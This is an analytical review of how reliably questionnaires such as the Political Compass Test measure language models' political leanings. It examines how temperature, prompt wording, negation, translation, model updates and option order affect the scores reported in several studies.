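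The example is symmetrical, but real statements need not be. If the probabilities of "agree" were 70% and 60%, both would become 100% at temperature zero. The variance would disappear and the average would rise from 0.65 to 1. Over a whole questionnaire, the total variance could also change, because a prompt may push many answers in the same direction while random flips partly cancel. The flat total that Debevc and colleagues found may therefore not hold for other models and prompts.

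The two model families also behaved differently. The curves for Gemma 3 stayed fairly flat down to a temperature of zero, which suggests that these models already put nearly all their probability on one answer. In Qwen 3, the uncertainty shifted much more strongly from one source to the other. Its economic scores were more sensitive to the prompt than its social scores at a temperature of 1, but at zero the social scores were more sensitive. The choice of temperature therefore matters little for Gemma but can change the results for Qwen.

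In this study, the average scores for the different political roles moved closer together as temperature rose, because flatter probabilities pull every answer towards the middle. The two studies therefore agree less closely on averages than the example implies, although Kamal and colleagues assigned no roles and used smaller models.

Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it maximises the differences between roles, but their own curves show the largest differences at 0. A better reason for choosing 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model whose probability is split between answers gets a score that reflects the split.

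### What a single run at temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability repeats its choice as reliably as a model that strongly favors one. The near-tie shows up in its answers only when the researcher changes the prompt, so a single run does not reveal it.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate a weak lean. Suppose a model has a 60% probability of giving the mild left answer to each of the 18 economic statements and a 40% probability of giving the mild right answer. Each mild answer lies about 0.35 points from the middle of its statement's range. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is 18 × 0.35 × (0.6 - 0.4), or about 1.3 points left of centre. At zero, it gives the left answer every time and scores 18 × 0.35, or about 6.3 points left, even though its underlying preference is the same.

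A real model is unlikely to be split 60–40 in the same direction on every statement, but a milder version of the effect is plausible. Repeating the run at temperature zero and averaging the results would not reveal it. Researchers can detect it by reading the label probabilities or by sampling many times at a positive temperature, but they still need to test several prompts.

### When the model behind the name changes

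Scores can also change between tests run months apart because a company may have replaced the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. For this reason, Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact model identifier returned with every call. Researchers can avoid the problem by using models with openly released weights, since the downloaded file stays the same.

The best-known claim of political drift comes from *“Turning right”?* (Liu, Panwang and Gu, 2025), which used an adapted PCT and bootstrapping to test several versions of ChatGPT, with more than 3,000 tests in total. Euronews (2025) instead gave that number as the repetitions for each model. It reported that ChatGPT was still on the libertarian left, but that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had moved significantly to the right over time. According to Gizmodo, GPT-3.5 had moved significantly more than GPT-4.

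A statistically significant difference between averages means that sampling noise is a poor explanation for the shift. But with thousands of test runs, even a small shift can be significant. If each version took the test 500 times and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be 0.08 points. A shift of 0.15 points would then be significant, though it is only an eighth of the standard deviation. Significance alone therefore doesn't establish that the shift is large enough to matter or that it would survive a change of prompt. PsyPost quotes the researchers on how hard it is to isolate all the outside variables that may contribute to the shift.

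Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected scores from three generations of OpenAI models on the same test under the same protocol, which allows a separate check of whether differences between models exceed sampling noise. In English, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored -5.65, -5.68 and -5.71 on the economic axis, and the 0.03-point differences between successive models are far smaller than the noise. On the social axis they scored -3.87, -5.28 and -6.09. With four runs per model, the first change of 1.41 points is more than five standard errors, and the second, of 0.81 points, is nearly four. Standard errors estimated from four runs are rough, but the shift in the libertarian direction is hard to attribute to sampling.

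So these models show no rightward shift in English. Liu, Panwang and Gu compared earlier versions of ChatGPT using their own adaptation of the test. Their result may still hold for those versions, but it can't be extended to later generations without a new measurement.

The same data show that measured drift can depend on the prompt's language even when it is larger than the noise. In French, the economic score moved 5.75 points to the left, from -0.87 for GPT-3.5 to -6.62 for GPT-4o, while the English score did not change. An English-only study would have found no economic difference between the two generations. Measured drift may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model responds to a particular prompt.

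Comparisons between published studies are weaker still. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, later work has used the GPT-3.5 results of Motoki and colleagues as a reference point for newer models. If a newer score differs from those results, the difference may come from the new model, but also from the different template, temperature and statement order. Even within their own project, Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not treat the differences they found with reworded statements as pure effects of wording, because they collected those answers in a separate session.

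*Changing Tunes* tracks political drift in models from Anthropic, Google and another major provider, using questions drawn from real changes in regulation instead of the PCT. These questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot, but they make drift harder to interpret, because an answer may change when the law does.

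## Rewording the instruction around a statement

A template change alters only the fixed text around the 62 statements and their four answer options. For example, "What is your opinion on the following proposition" might become "What is your view on the following proposition". A person with an opinion about taxing the rich would presumably give the same answer to both, but a model receives different inputs, so its answer probabilities will differ at least slightly. The scores of the five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested varied between identical runs by about 0.4 points on the economic axis and 0.3 on the social axis. A template's effect has to be clearly larger than that to be distinguishable from this variation in a single run.

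### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Röttger and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in January 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They wrote ten opening questions, three of which asked for the model's "opinion" ("what is", "state", "share with me"). The others asked what it thought, how it felt about the proposition, how it perceived it, or what its view, verdict, thoughts or perspective were. They kept the options and the instruction to choose the same and set the temperature to zero, so almost any change in the score had to come from the question's wording.

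They used only two of their ten models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, because these gave usable answers most often when the prompt pressed them to choose. The two versions of GPT-4 almost never picked an option, so the result can't be extended to them. For each of the two models, these are the templates that put its scores furthest apart:

| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
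| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective on" | -3.6 | -5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | "How do you perceive" | -6.0 | -3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | -1.5 | -1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | -3.2 | -4.4 |

On the two-dimensional chart, Mistral moved 2.9 points and GPT-3.5 moved 3.0. Both distances are greater than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's website placed them before the 2020 election, but that gap was small, at less than three points on a chart 20 points wide. Neither model left the left-libertarian quadrant under any of the ten templates.

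Ten templates make 45 pairs, and the table shows only the most extreme pair for each model, so the typical difference was smaller. On either axis, the ten scores must have spanned at least the gap in the table and at most the full distance on the chart, or between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Ten draws from a normal curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation between templates was probably between 0.55 and 1 point. Two researchers who each picked one of these templates at random would then publish scores 0.6 to 1.1 points apart on average. Setting the temperature to zero probably widened the gap, because it turns near-ties into full reversals.

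Mistral agreed with a statement under one template and disagreed under another for 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so for 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when the prompt asked for its view. These counts are high for such small changes in wording, but a respondent who guessed at random under each of ten templates would contradict itself on almost all 62 statements.

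Röttger and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Feng and colleagues wrote six paraphrases of their template and six of each statement. Stability differed between models in that study too, and an earlier version of GPT-3.5 was the most stable. Two models are therefore too few to tell how much rewording would have changed the answers of a typical model of that period.

### Statistical tests on open models

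Kamal and colleagues used these same ten templates in their temperature experiment, with eight runs of each per model. They used an analysis of variance to test whether scores differed between templates. Its test statistic, F, compares the variance between the templates' average scores with the variance among runs of the same template, and should be around 1 if the template makes no difference.

| Model | Economic F | Economic p | Social F | Social p |
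|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 102 | below 0.001 | 818 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | below 0.001 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | below 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 3.40 | 0.012 | 1.53 | 0.20 |

The template affected every model's economic score, but it had a detectable effect on only Gemma's social score. The social results for Falcon and Mistral are identical in every printed digit. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

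Finding no effect on the social axis is weak evidence that the template doesn't matter there. The test treats everything except the template as noise, including the effect of the number of beams on Falcon and Llama. This extra noise lowers F for those two models and could hide a real effect of the template.

A large F also doesn't mean a large shift. Gemma's F of 818 could come from templates with very different averages, or from runs of the same template that hardly differed. Temperature and top-k changed almost nothing in these models, so many of the eight runs were probably near copies of one another, which would make the p-values overstate the evidence. Kamal and colleagues don't give the shifts between templates in compass points, so their tests show that the template affects some scores, but not how much.

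A larger analysis by the same team did find an effect on the social axis. They retrained each model on eight datasets, including film reviews, maths problems and political news, and pooled the results with the original model's, for a total of about 670 tests per model. The template had a significant effect on both axes for all four models, and the largest of the eight p-values was 0.00006. Most of the tests were on retrained copies, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original models.

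The contrast between the axes also disappears in a smaller model. For Llama 3.2 1B, the template clearly affected the social score both at full precision and after rounding to 4 bits. Its effect on the economic score was significant at full precision but not after rounding (p = 0.19), the reverse of the pattern in the larger Llama. The four models in the table are therefore not enough to conclude that template changes don't affect social scores.

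Kamal and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 8 Values test, which returns four independent scores. They write that the template significantly affected all four scores in every model, but their results include two exceptions among the 16 combinations of model and score, both for Falcon. The other 14 still show that the problem isn't peculiar to the Political Compass Test.

### Instruction wording among other changes

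Debevc and colleagues included five wordings of the answering instruction in their 300 configurations. These wordings vary more than Röttger and colleagues' questions. Some involve role-play, some ask for only the answer or an immediate response, and some present the task as classification.

The wording of the instruction had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all seven models with more than one billion parameters, but in a sample this large, even a small effect can be significant. Language, which the team counts among the strongest influences, often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The team describes the wording of the instruction as important in some of the results for the social axis, where Kamal and colleagues had found little effect in their first tests. Putting the options before the question had a significant effect in most models, but it was consistently smaller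 than the effect of language.

These shifts of well under a point can't be compared directly with the three points that Röttger and colleagues found. Three points is the largest of 45 differences at a temperature of zero, whereas Debevc and colleagues report a typical shift, calculated from probabilities at a temperature of 1. It is fairer to compare that shift with the estimated spread of 0.55 to 1 point between the ten templates, which is of the same order. The design can't isolate the effect of one wording in one language with one set of labels, so a particular user could still see a larger shift than the average.

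Instruction wording also affects the same models outside the questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues had them judge whether texts were hate speech, using differently worded instructions. Across instructions, the average probability of a "hate" verdict had a standard deviation of 0.22 for Gemma 3 1B and between 0.06 and 0.10 for the other seven models. So the movement on the compass probably comes at least partly from a general sensitivity to instructions, which a model can show without being unusually undecided about politics.

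*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found more stable answers with a different questionnaire, policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. The original prompt told each model to pretend to be an American voter. Three alternatives reworded that instruction, a fourth dropped the pretence, and a fifth asked for an answer "as an LLM". The study used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between sets of answers. Kappa is 0 if they match only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they match completely. Refusals counted as a separate kind of answer. The "as an LLM" prompt changed the answers most, and several models declined to take a position. Among the models that still answered most questions, average kappa stayed above 0.6.

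The paper takes this as a sign that its ideological estimates don't depend on the role-play wording. That seems fair for a broad label such as "leans Democratic", but the same amount of change can make coordinates on the Political Compass Test unreliable. If a model supports half of the policies and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.6 means that 80% of its answers match and 20% change. On the Political Compass Test, 20% would be about 12 statements. A mild reversal moves the score by roughly 0.7 points on an economic statement and 0.25 on a social one, so 12 reversals in random directions would typically move the economic score by 1.3 points and the social score by 0.7.

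### Whether the ten questions mean the same

Different answers to different templates count as unreliability only if the templates are equivalent versions of the same question. Röttger and colleagues call their ten questions minimal paraphrases, but they don't report checking them with human readers. "View" and "opinion" are close to interchangeable. "How do you perceive" is less close, because a person can perceive a proposition as popular, dated or provocative without taking a side. "How do you feel" could invite an emotional reaction, and "verdict" suggests a considered judgement.

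Whether "perceive" counts as a paraphrase affects the headline distances of 2.9 and 3.0 points, because it is one of the two wordings that produced the largest shift in each model. If it doesn't count, neither do those distances, and the largest gap among the other nine templates is no larger and probably smaller. The contradiction over sex outside marriage would remain, because it arose between "thoughts" and "view", and it is hard to find a difference in meaning between those two wordings that would turn agreement into disagreement.

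The answer format also limits how much the meaning of an answer can vary. In a free reply, a model could describe a claim as typical of libertarians. Here it has to choose among four degrees of agreement, and "disagree" would naturally mean the same thing after any of the ten questions.

If meaning caused the shifts, different models should also tend to move in the same direction. On the social axis they did: "perceive" gave both models a less libertarian score than the template at the other end of their range. On the economic axis it put Mistral further left and GPT-3.5 closer to the centre. The comparison is loose, because the other template was "perspective" for Mistral and "state your opinion" for GPT-3.5. In Kamal and colleagues' tests of Gemma and Mistral, the effect of the template also differed between the original model and its retrained copies, although the questions had the same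 meaning for all of them. Meaning may explain some of the movement, but probably not all of it. Putting the ten questions to randomly assigned groups of people would give a better idea of how much it explains.

Some researchers deliberately vary which attitude the question asks about. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models on politicians' social media posts with five direct prompts, which ask about alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support. A voter might agree with the claim in a post but dislike its tone, and so answer the agreement and favorability questions differently without being inconsistent. Researchers who use such questions have to decide in advance which differences would count as errors.

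If the ten questions used by Röttger and colleagues measure different things, the spread in Mistral's scores is not measurement error, and averaging the scores would mix separate quantities. Mistral would then have no single economic coordinate. It would score -3.6 for its perspective and -6.0 for how it perceives the statements, and researchers would have to state which they meant to measure. Coordinates from studies that used different questions could not be compared. If the ten questions measure the same thing, the spread is error, and a score from one question is an imprecise estimate of the average over all of them. The unqualified claim that Mistral scores -3.6 is wrong in either case, but the claim that it falls in the left-libertarian quadrant holds for all ten questions.

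### Why the instability gathers on some statements

Both models stayed on the same side of most statements under every template, Mistral on 48 and GPT-3.5 on 39. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models had something like a stable persona on some statements, while on others prompting them was more like drawing from a range of opinions.

A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model has only two answers, and that a new template raises the logit of "agree" by 0.5 relative to "disagree" on every statement. If the probability of "agree" was 45% for one statement, it rises to 57%, and at a temperature of zero the answer flips. If it was 10% for another, it rises to only 15%, and the answer stays the same. On this account, stable and unstable statements differ only in how close the model was to a tie, and a larger shift would flip more answers.

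The stable answers help explain why the quadrant did not change. If GPT-3.5's 23 unstable statements were divided between the axes in the same proportion as the whole test, about seven would be economic and 16 social. Using the rough steps for mild reversals, they could move its economic score by at most about 4.7 points and its social score by at most about 4.0, even if every answer changed sides in the same political direction. For Mistral's 14 unstable statements, the limits would be about 2.8 and 2.4. The shifts in the table stay within these limits, though changes in the strength of an answer would add a little. The stable answers limit how far a model can move, but they keep it in its quadrant only if they place it far enough from the axes.

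Giving the same answer under ten templates doesn't establish that a model has a settled position. If one template in twenty would reverse its answer to a statement, a random sample of ten would include no such template about 60% of the time. All ten templates also listed the options in the same order and pressed the model to choose one, so either feature could explain the consistent answers. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral agreed with one statement under all ten templates, but argued against it every time they asked it to take a clear stance in a free-form text, such as a blog post or newspaper commentary.

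## Rewording the statement itself

Röttger and colleagues kept the 62 statements unchanged and reworded only the question around them. Rewording a statement is riskier, because even a slight change to its claim can change which answer is correct.

### Four kinds of rewording

Researchers reword statements in four ways. The examples reword a statement from a Polish voter questionnaire, that taxes should be increased for top earners.

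| Rewording | Example | What a consistent respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "People with the highest incomes should pay more tax" | Gives the same answer |
| Negation | "Taxes should not be increased for top earners" | Reverses the answer |
| Semantic opposite | "Taxes should be reduced for top earners" | Usually reverses the answer |
| Translation | "Deberían subirse los impuestos a quienes más ganan" | Gives the same answer |

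A semantic opposite reverses a statement's meaning without the word "not". The table includes "usually" because someone who wants taxes to stay as they are can consistently reject both an increase and a reduction. Two "disagree" answers to a statement and its semantic opposite are therefore weak evidence of unreliability, while two "agree" answers are much stronger evidence.

To score a negated PCT, the researcher first reverses each answer, so that "strongly agree" with the negated statement counts as "strongly disagree" with the original. A consistent respondent then gets the same coordinates on both versions.

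### Negated statements and the habit of agreeing

In 2023 Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT five variants of the test. They concluded that ChatGPT was left-libertarian, though it looked more centrist when they negated the statements. Also in 2023, Feng and colleagues reworded statements with six automatic paraphrasing tools. This method is quick, but it can change a statement's meaning without anyone noticing. Both studies tested models that companies have long since replaced.

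A model could look more centrist on a negated test because it misread the statements, without holding moderate views. Suppose it scores -5 on the original test and overlooks the "not" in 20% of the negated statements, spread evenly over the questionnaire. It gives those statements its original answers, which the scoring then reverses, so they count for the other side. The score becomes -5 × (0.8 - 0.2), or -3.

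Another possible cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers know from human respondents. A model that always agrees gives the same answer to every paraphrase, so it looks perfectly reliable in a paraphrase test. Testing each statement alongside its negation can reveal acquiescence, because a consistent respondent agrees with only one of the two. If a model agrees with 70% of the original statements and 50% of their negations, it must have agreed with both sides of at least 20% of the pairs, because the two shares add up to 120%.

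Always giving the same answer also affects the coordinates, mainly on the social axis, where a model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score about +4.4. On a negated version of the test, it would score about as far on the other side of zero, so the average of the two would be close to zero. Debevc and colleagues point out that their design can't remove this effect. They reorder the answer options, which cancels a preference for the first option, but a model that always agrees will choose "agree" wherever it appears.

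Newer models still have the problem, at least on yes/no questions. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of rewording on several open and commercial models. Two of the rewordings added phrases that invite agreement, one more strongly than the other, and many models then said "yes" more often. Replacing a word with its antonym caused particular trouble. Some of these tendencies were already present in models trained only to continue text, and the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot did not fully remove them.

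Models can also lean towards "no". Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked models to predict how Swiss members of parliament had answered a question, given 60 of each politician's other answers. The basic version of OLMo, an open model, predicted "no" all 1,222 times. The version trained to follow instructions predicted "yes" 66 times. The basic version no longer always predicted "no" when the prompt contained fewer example answers, so the long prompt was partly responsible.

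### Five hundred versions of each statement

Most early checks used fewer than ten paraphrases per statement. *Yes, no, maybe?* (Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, 2024) used 500 for each PCT statement, or 31,000 in all. If a model agrees with half of the possible wordings, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten independent paraphrases and about two with 500.

They compared masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text, with generative models, the type behind chatbots, which continue a text from left to right. For each they measured validity, here the share of prompts that produced a usable answer, and stability, or how consistent the answers were across paraphrases. All the masked models had high validity, but the generative models did not consistently give a usable answer to a forced choice between two options. A likely reason is that a masked model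 has to put one word in a fixed place, whereas a generative model can begin a sentence about something else.

Stability varied widely between statements, even within one model. Models with high overall stability still reversed some answers under certain paraphrases. A model's average stability is therefore a poor guide to its stability on any single statement, and its PCT coordinates depend on which answers change.

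Haller and colleagues give a clear example from Llama 3.1 8B in their later paper. The model's most probable answer was "no" to the paraphrase "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures", but "yes" to another saying that someone who has committed no crime need not be anxious about such measures. "Anxious" is a little weaker than "fear", but it is hard to think of a political position that accepts one claim and rejects the other.

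Haller and colleagues also found that models tended to agree more with statements that had a high sentiment score, a number that software assigns to a text according to how positive its words are. The later paper lists the length of the statement as another influence. If tone itself causes the agreement, a more upbeat paraphrase will make a model agree more, which will move its score toward whichever side agreement counts for. But the association alone doesn't show that tone is the cause, because a positively worded statement may also make a claim that few people would reject.

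*Yes, no, maybe?* concludes that questionnaires made for people may not suit language models. That seems right for measuring a model's precise coordinate, but it goes further than the evidence requires for identifying its quadrant. A model whose answers to a dozen statements are unstable can still answer enough of the others consistently to stay left of centre.

### A stricter test with voting-advice statements

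*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest test that includes negations and opposites. Instead of the PCT, it uses 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's opinions with those of parties. The statements came from elections between 2021 and 2023 in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and a native speaker wrote a negation and a semantic opposite. The models received everything in English translation. Native speakers checked the paraphrases of only 20 statements.

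The team drew 30 answers to every prompt, sorted them into for and against, and used a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for the share in favour. The model passed only if that interval contained neither 45% nor 55%. This required about 22 of the 30 answers to be on the same side. A model answering at random would pass on fewer than 2% of prompts.

A statement counted as reliable only if it passed four further tests. The model's majority answer had to stay the same across the three paraphrases and when the two answer labels were swapped, and it had to reverse both when the statement was negated and when it was replaced by its opposite. A model whose majority answer to each version was random would pass the negation test half the time but the paraphrase test only one time in eight, because the original and all three paraphrases have to match.

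For a human comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements, along with one reworded version of each kind. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original and reworded statements, with 0 meaning chance agreement. Kappa should be negative for negations and opposites, because the answers should differ.

| Respondent | Parameters | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
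| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.60 | -0.10 | -0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.17 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 0.66 | -0.27 | -0.33 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.63 | -0.36 | -0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 billion (assumed) | 0.65 | -0.30 | -0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| Students | | 0.90 | -0.69 | -0.65 |

The largest Llama was as consistent as the students on paraphrases. Every model was much less consistent than the students on negations and opposites, where the two smallest did no better than guessing.

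Kappa may exaggerate the gap, however. It can reach -1 only if a respondent agrees with exactly half of the original statements. If the share is p, and the respondent reverses every answer without fail, the value is

kappa = -2p(1 - p) / (1 - 2p(1 - p))

For p = 0.7 this gives -0.72, and for p = 0.85 it gives -0.34. A person who agreed with 70% of the statements and never contradicted themselves would score about the same as these students, and an equally consistent model that agreed with 85% would score about the same as Llama 2 70B. The models tended to agree with the statements they answered reliably, so the larger models may have handled negation better than the table suggests. Working out how much better would require each respondent's share of agreement.

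The human figures are rough as well. Six people is a small group, and only one of them had English as a mother tongue.

### Does reliability grow with size?

Ceron and colleagues conclude that reliability grows with model size. Within the Llama 2 family, agreement between paraphrases rose from 0.52 at 7 billion parameters to 0.63 at 13 billion and 0.89 at 70 billion. Llama 2 70B gave a clear majority answer to more than 80% of the statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B and Flan-T5.

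The other models follow the trend with size less closely. Flan-T5 often did better than the somewhat larger Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 was nearly as reliable as Llama 2 70B and passed the negation and opposite tests more often, although the paper gives its size as less than a third of Llama 2 70B's. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of scale. All these models also predate 2025, and a trend from 7 to 70 billion parameters in one old family may not hold for current models.

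Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, tested more recent models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. They used 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, each with five paraphrases, and set the temperature to zero. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither". For the three steadiest models, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer across paraphrases of the same question.

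That figure is less impressive than it sounds. With five paraphrases and two possible answers, at least three answers always match, and choosing "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would average 69% agreement. A model that ignored the question and said "yes" nine times out of ten would average 90%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and separates the models much more clearly. It was 0.67 for Claude and 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts. Both may have said "yes" to nearly everything, which would explain both results, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

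The paper attributes the differences more to training and design than to size. That may be correct, but the paper gives a parameter count only for Llama 3 70B, so this comparison can't establish it.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from paraphrases that change a question's meaning. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and "Do you support the idea of publicly funded college education for all citizens?" A voter who wants generous public funding and a modest fee could answer "no" to the first paraphrase and "yes" to the second. One of the two researchers checked all the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, and a second reader might have corrected more. The kappas are therefore probably too low a measure of the models' consistency.

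### The leaning that remains on reliable statements

If wording can reverse answers, the leftward lean might be an artefact of the questionnaire's particular statements. Ceron and colleagues tested this by removing every statement that failed any of the five tests and comparing the remaining answers with those of left, centre and right parties.

Left and centre parties agreed with the statements more often than right parties did, so a model that always agreed would have looked left-wing. To account for this possible acquiescence bias, the team analysed agreement and disagreement separately. The disagreements are more convincing because a model that rejected statements at random would match right parties most often, yet all the models were still closest to the left. For Llama 2 70B, the match was 10% with left parties, 5% with centre parties and 2.5% with right parties. The percentages are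 low because reliable disagreements made up only a small part of the questionnaire.

This is good evidence that the larger models' lean wasn't just a reaction to particular words. Too few statements were left to support much of a claim about the small models. The paper limits its conclusion to models with at least 20 billion parameters, which here means Llama 2 70B and, if its assumed size is right, GPT-3.5.

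The lean also varied by issue. The medium and large models supported an expanded welfare state and a liberal society. Llama 2 13B and the two large models also tended to favour law-and-order policies, which the paper associates with the right. None of the models took a clear position on migration. The PCT would combine support for strict policing and support for social freedom into one social coordinate, where they would partly cancel out.

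A researcher who filters out unreliable answers has to replace them to calculate a coordinate, because the PCT's scoring rule needs all 62 answers. Using the middle of each statement's range, for example, would pull the score towards the centre, most strongly for the least reliable models.

### A two-point shift that disappeared

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested rewording on the PCT itself with newer models. They used the translation program DeepL to translate the statements into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. Because DeepL chose the new wordings, the researchers could not pick convenient ones, but they also relied on it to preserve the meaning.

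With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. With the reworded statements, the difference was -0.031. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain this change of 2.16 points. With the official wording, the difference between languages had a standard deviation of 0.98 points across runs, and each published figure is an average of four runs. If the reworded test is equally noisy, the change is about three standard errors.

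GPT-3.5's French score also came closer to its English score, going from 4.781 points further right to 2.594. The difference between its Spanish and French scores hardly changed, from -2.656 to -2.625. The simplest explanation is that the new wording shifted the English score about two points to the right and either left the Spanish and French scores where they were or moved both by the same amount. This fits the other results, in which four of the five models moved right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on the reworded English test. Because the team collected these answers in separate sessions, wording may not explain all of the change.

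Changes of this size are larger than most of the economic differences between these models in English, so they matter when ranking models. They are too small to move any of the models across the centre of the axis. Mistral Large, the nearest to the centre in English at -4.87, would still score -2.4 after the largest change.

Individual answers seemed stable. With the five models pooled, average answers to the official and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. GPT-3.5 was less stable than the other models, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.82.

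A high correlation and a changed score can go together because the correlation looks at the pattern of all 62 answers, while the score adds up weighted changes on one axis. If both sets of answers have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, then

r = 1 - D/(2σ²)

where r is the correlation and D is the average squared change per statement. The answers run from 0 to 3, so a standard deviation of 1 is realistic. Suppose that three economic answers change from "disagree" to "agree" and the rest stay the same. D is then 3/62, and the correlation is still 0.98. But each of those changes moves the economic score by about 0.7 points, so if all three point in the same political direction, the score moves by 2.1.

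Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.92 allows about ten one-step changes, and GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.81 allows about 24. Around seven of those 24 would be on economic statements. If five moved right and two moved left, the score would again rise by about 2.1 points. The difference between two languages' scores is even more fragile, because rewording can change it by moving either score. Item correlations can't show that a coordinate stays stable under rewording, so researchers who want to show this have to report the coordinate itself.

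### Translation as the limiting case

A translation is a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original. Only people who know both languages can check whether it makes the same claim, and some claims have no exact equivalent in the other language. When a model's score changes with the language, the change may come from the model, the translation or both.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of the translators' wording as far as they could by replacing the official Spanish and French versions with DeepL's translations. DeepL's Spanish differed from the official version in 55 of the 62 statements. The differences between languages stayed much the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 or more across models. Of the 13 differences that had kept their sign when the team resampled the statements, 12 did so again with the new translations. The team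 also checked every statement for changes in meaning before looking at any answers. Leaving out the ten doubtful ones did not reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English. The official translations are therefore not the main cause of the differences between languages. The English text did not change in this test, which may be why the results held so much better than they did with the reworded questionnaire.

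Other studies also find large effects of language. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' summary, Helwe and colleagues (2025) gave machine-translated versions of the PCT to 15 models in 33 languages, and changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as far as assigning it a nationality. Gurgurov and colleagues used official translations in 14 languages and found more significant differences between languages in larger models. Ceron and colleagues' results on paraphrases might lead one to expect the opposite. This could be because larger models' answers vary less, which makes a difference of a given size easier to detect.

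Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 239 voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found negligible overall differences between languages. Answers differed noticeably on only a few policy issues, such as environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

Their choice of models probably accounts for part of the disagreement. They began with 15 models and kept only the six multilingual ones that met their robustness criteria. A model that changes its answer when a sentence is reworded in English will often also change it when the sentence is translated into Italian, so removing such models also removes some of the apparent effect of language. Among the models Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 differed most between languages and changed its answers most under rewording,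 and a similar filter might well have excluded it.

It can't explain all of the disagreement, because the French and English social scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large differed by more than two points even though both models answered fairly steadily. The similarity of Western European languages doesn't explain the disagreement either, since both studies include English, Spanish and French. The main remaining explanation is the questionnaire. Voting-advice statements propose specific policies, while many PCT statements are general maxims whose wording is more open to interpretation. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues switched to another test of general ideology, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, they still found differences between languages, but in different models and sometimes in the opposite direction. Giving the PCT to the six models that Weeber and colleagues kept would show how much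 of the disagreement comes from the statements and how much from the models.

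## Reordering the options, the answer labels and the statements

Reordering the answers can't change what a statement claims, though negating or translating the statement may. If reordering changes a model's score by more than the usual variation between runs, the format is affecting the score. Researchers can reorder the four answer options, the letters or numbers attached to them, or the 62 statements if the model sees several in one conversation.

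### Position bias and label bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or number. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3 Mini, a small older model. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as options A to D, the model correctly answered A. When heat moved to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A, choosing electrical, solar and light respectively. Heat kept 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in these three versions, so the model still gave the right answer considerable weight, but the option at A got more.

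The example doesn't show which of the two biases was responsible, because the first option always had the letter A. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the letters independently of the order of the options.

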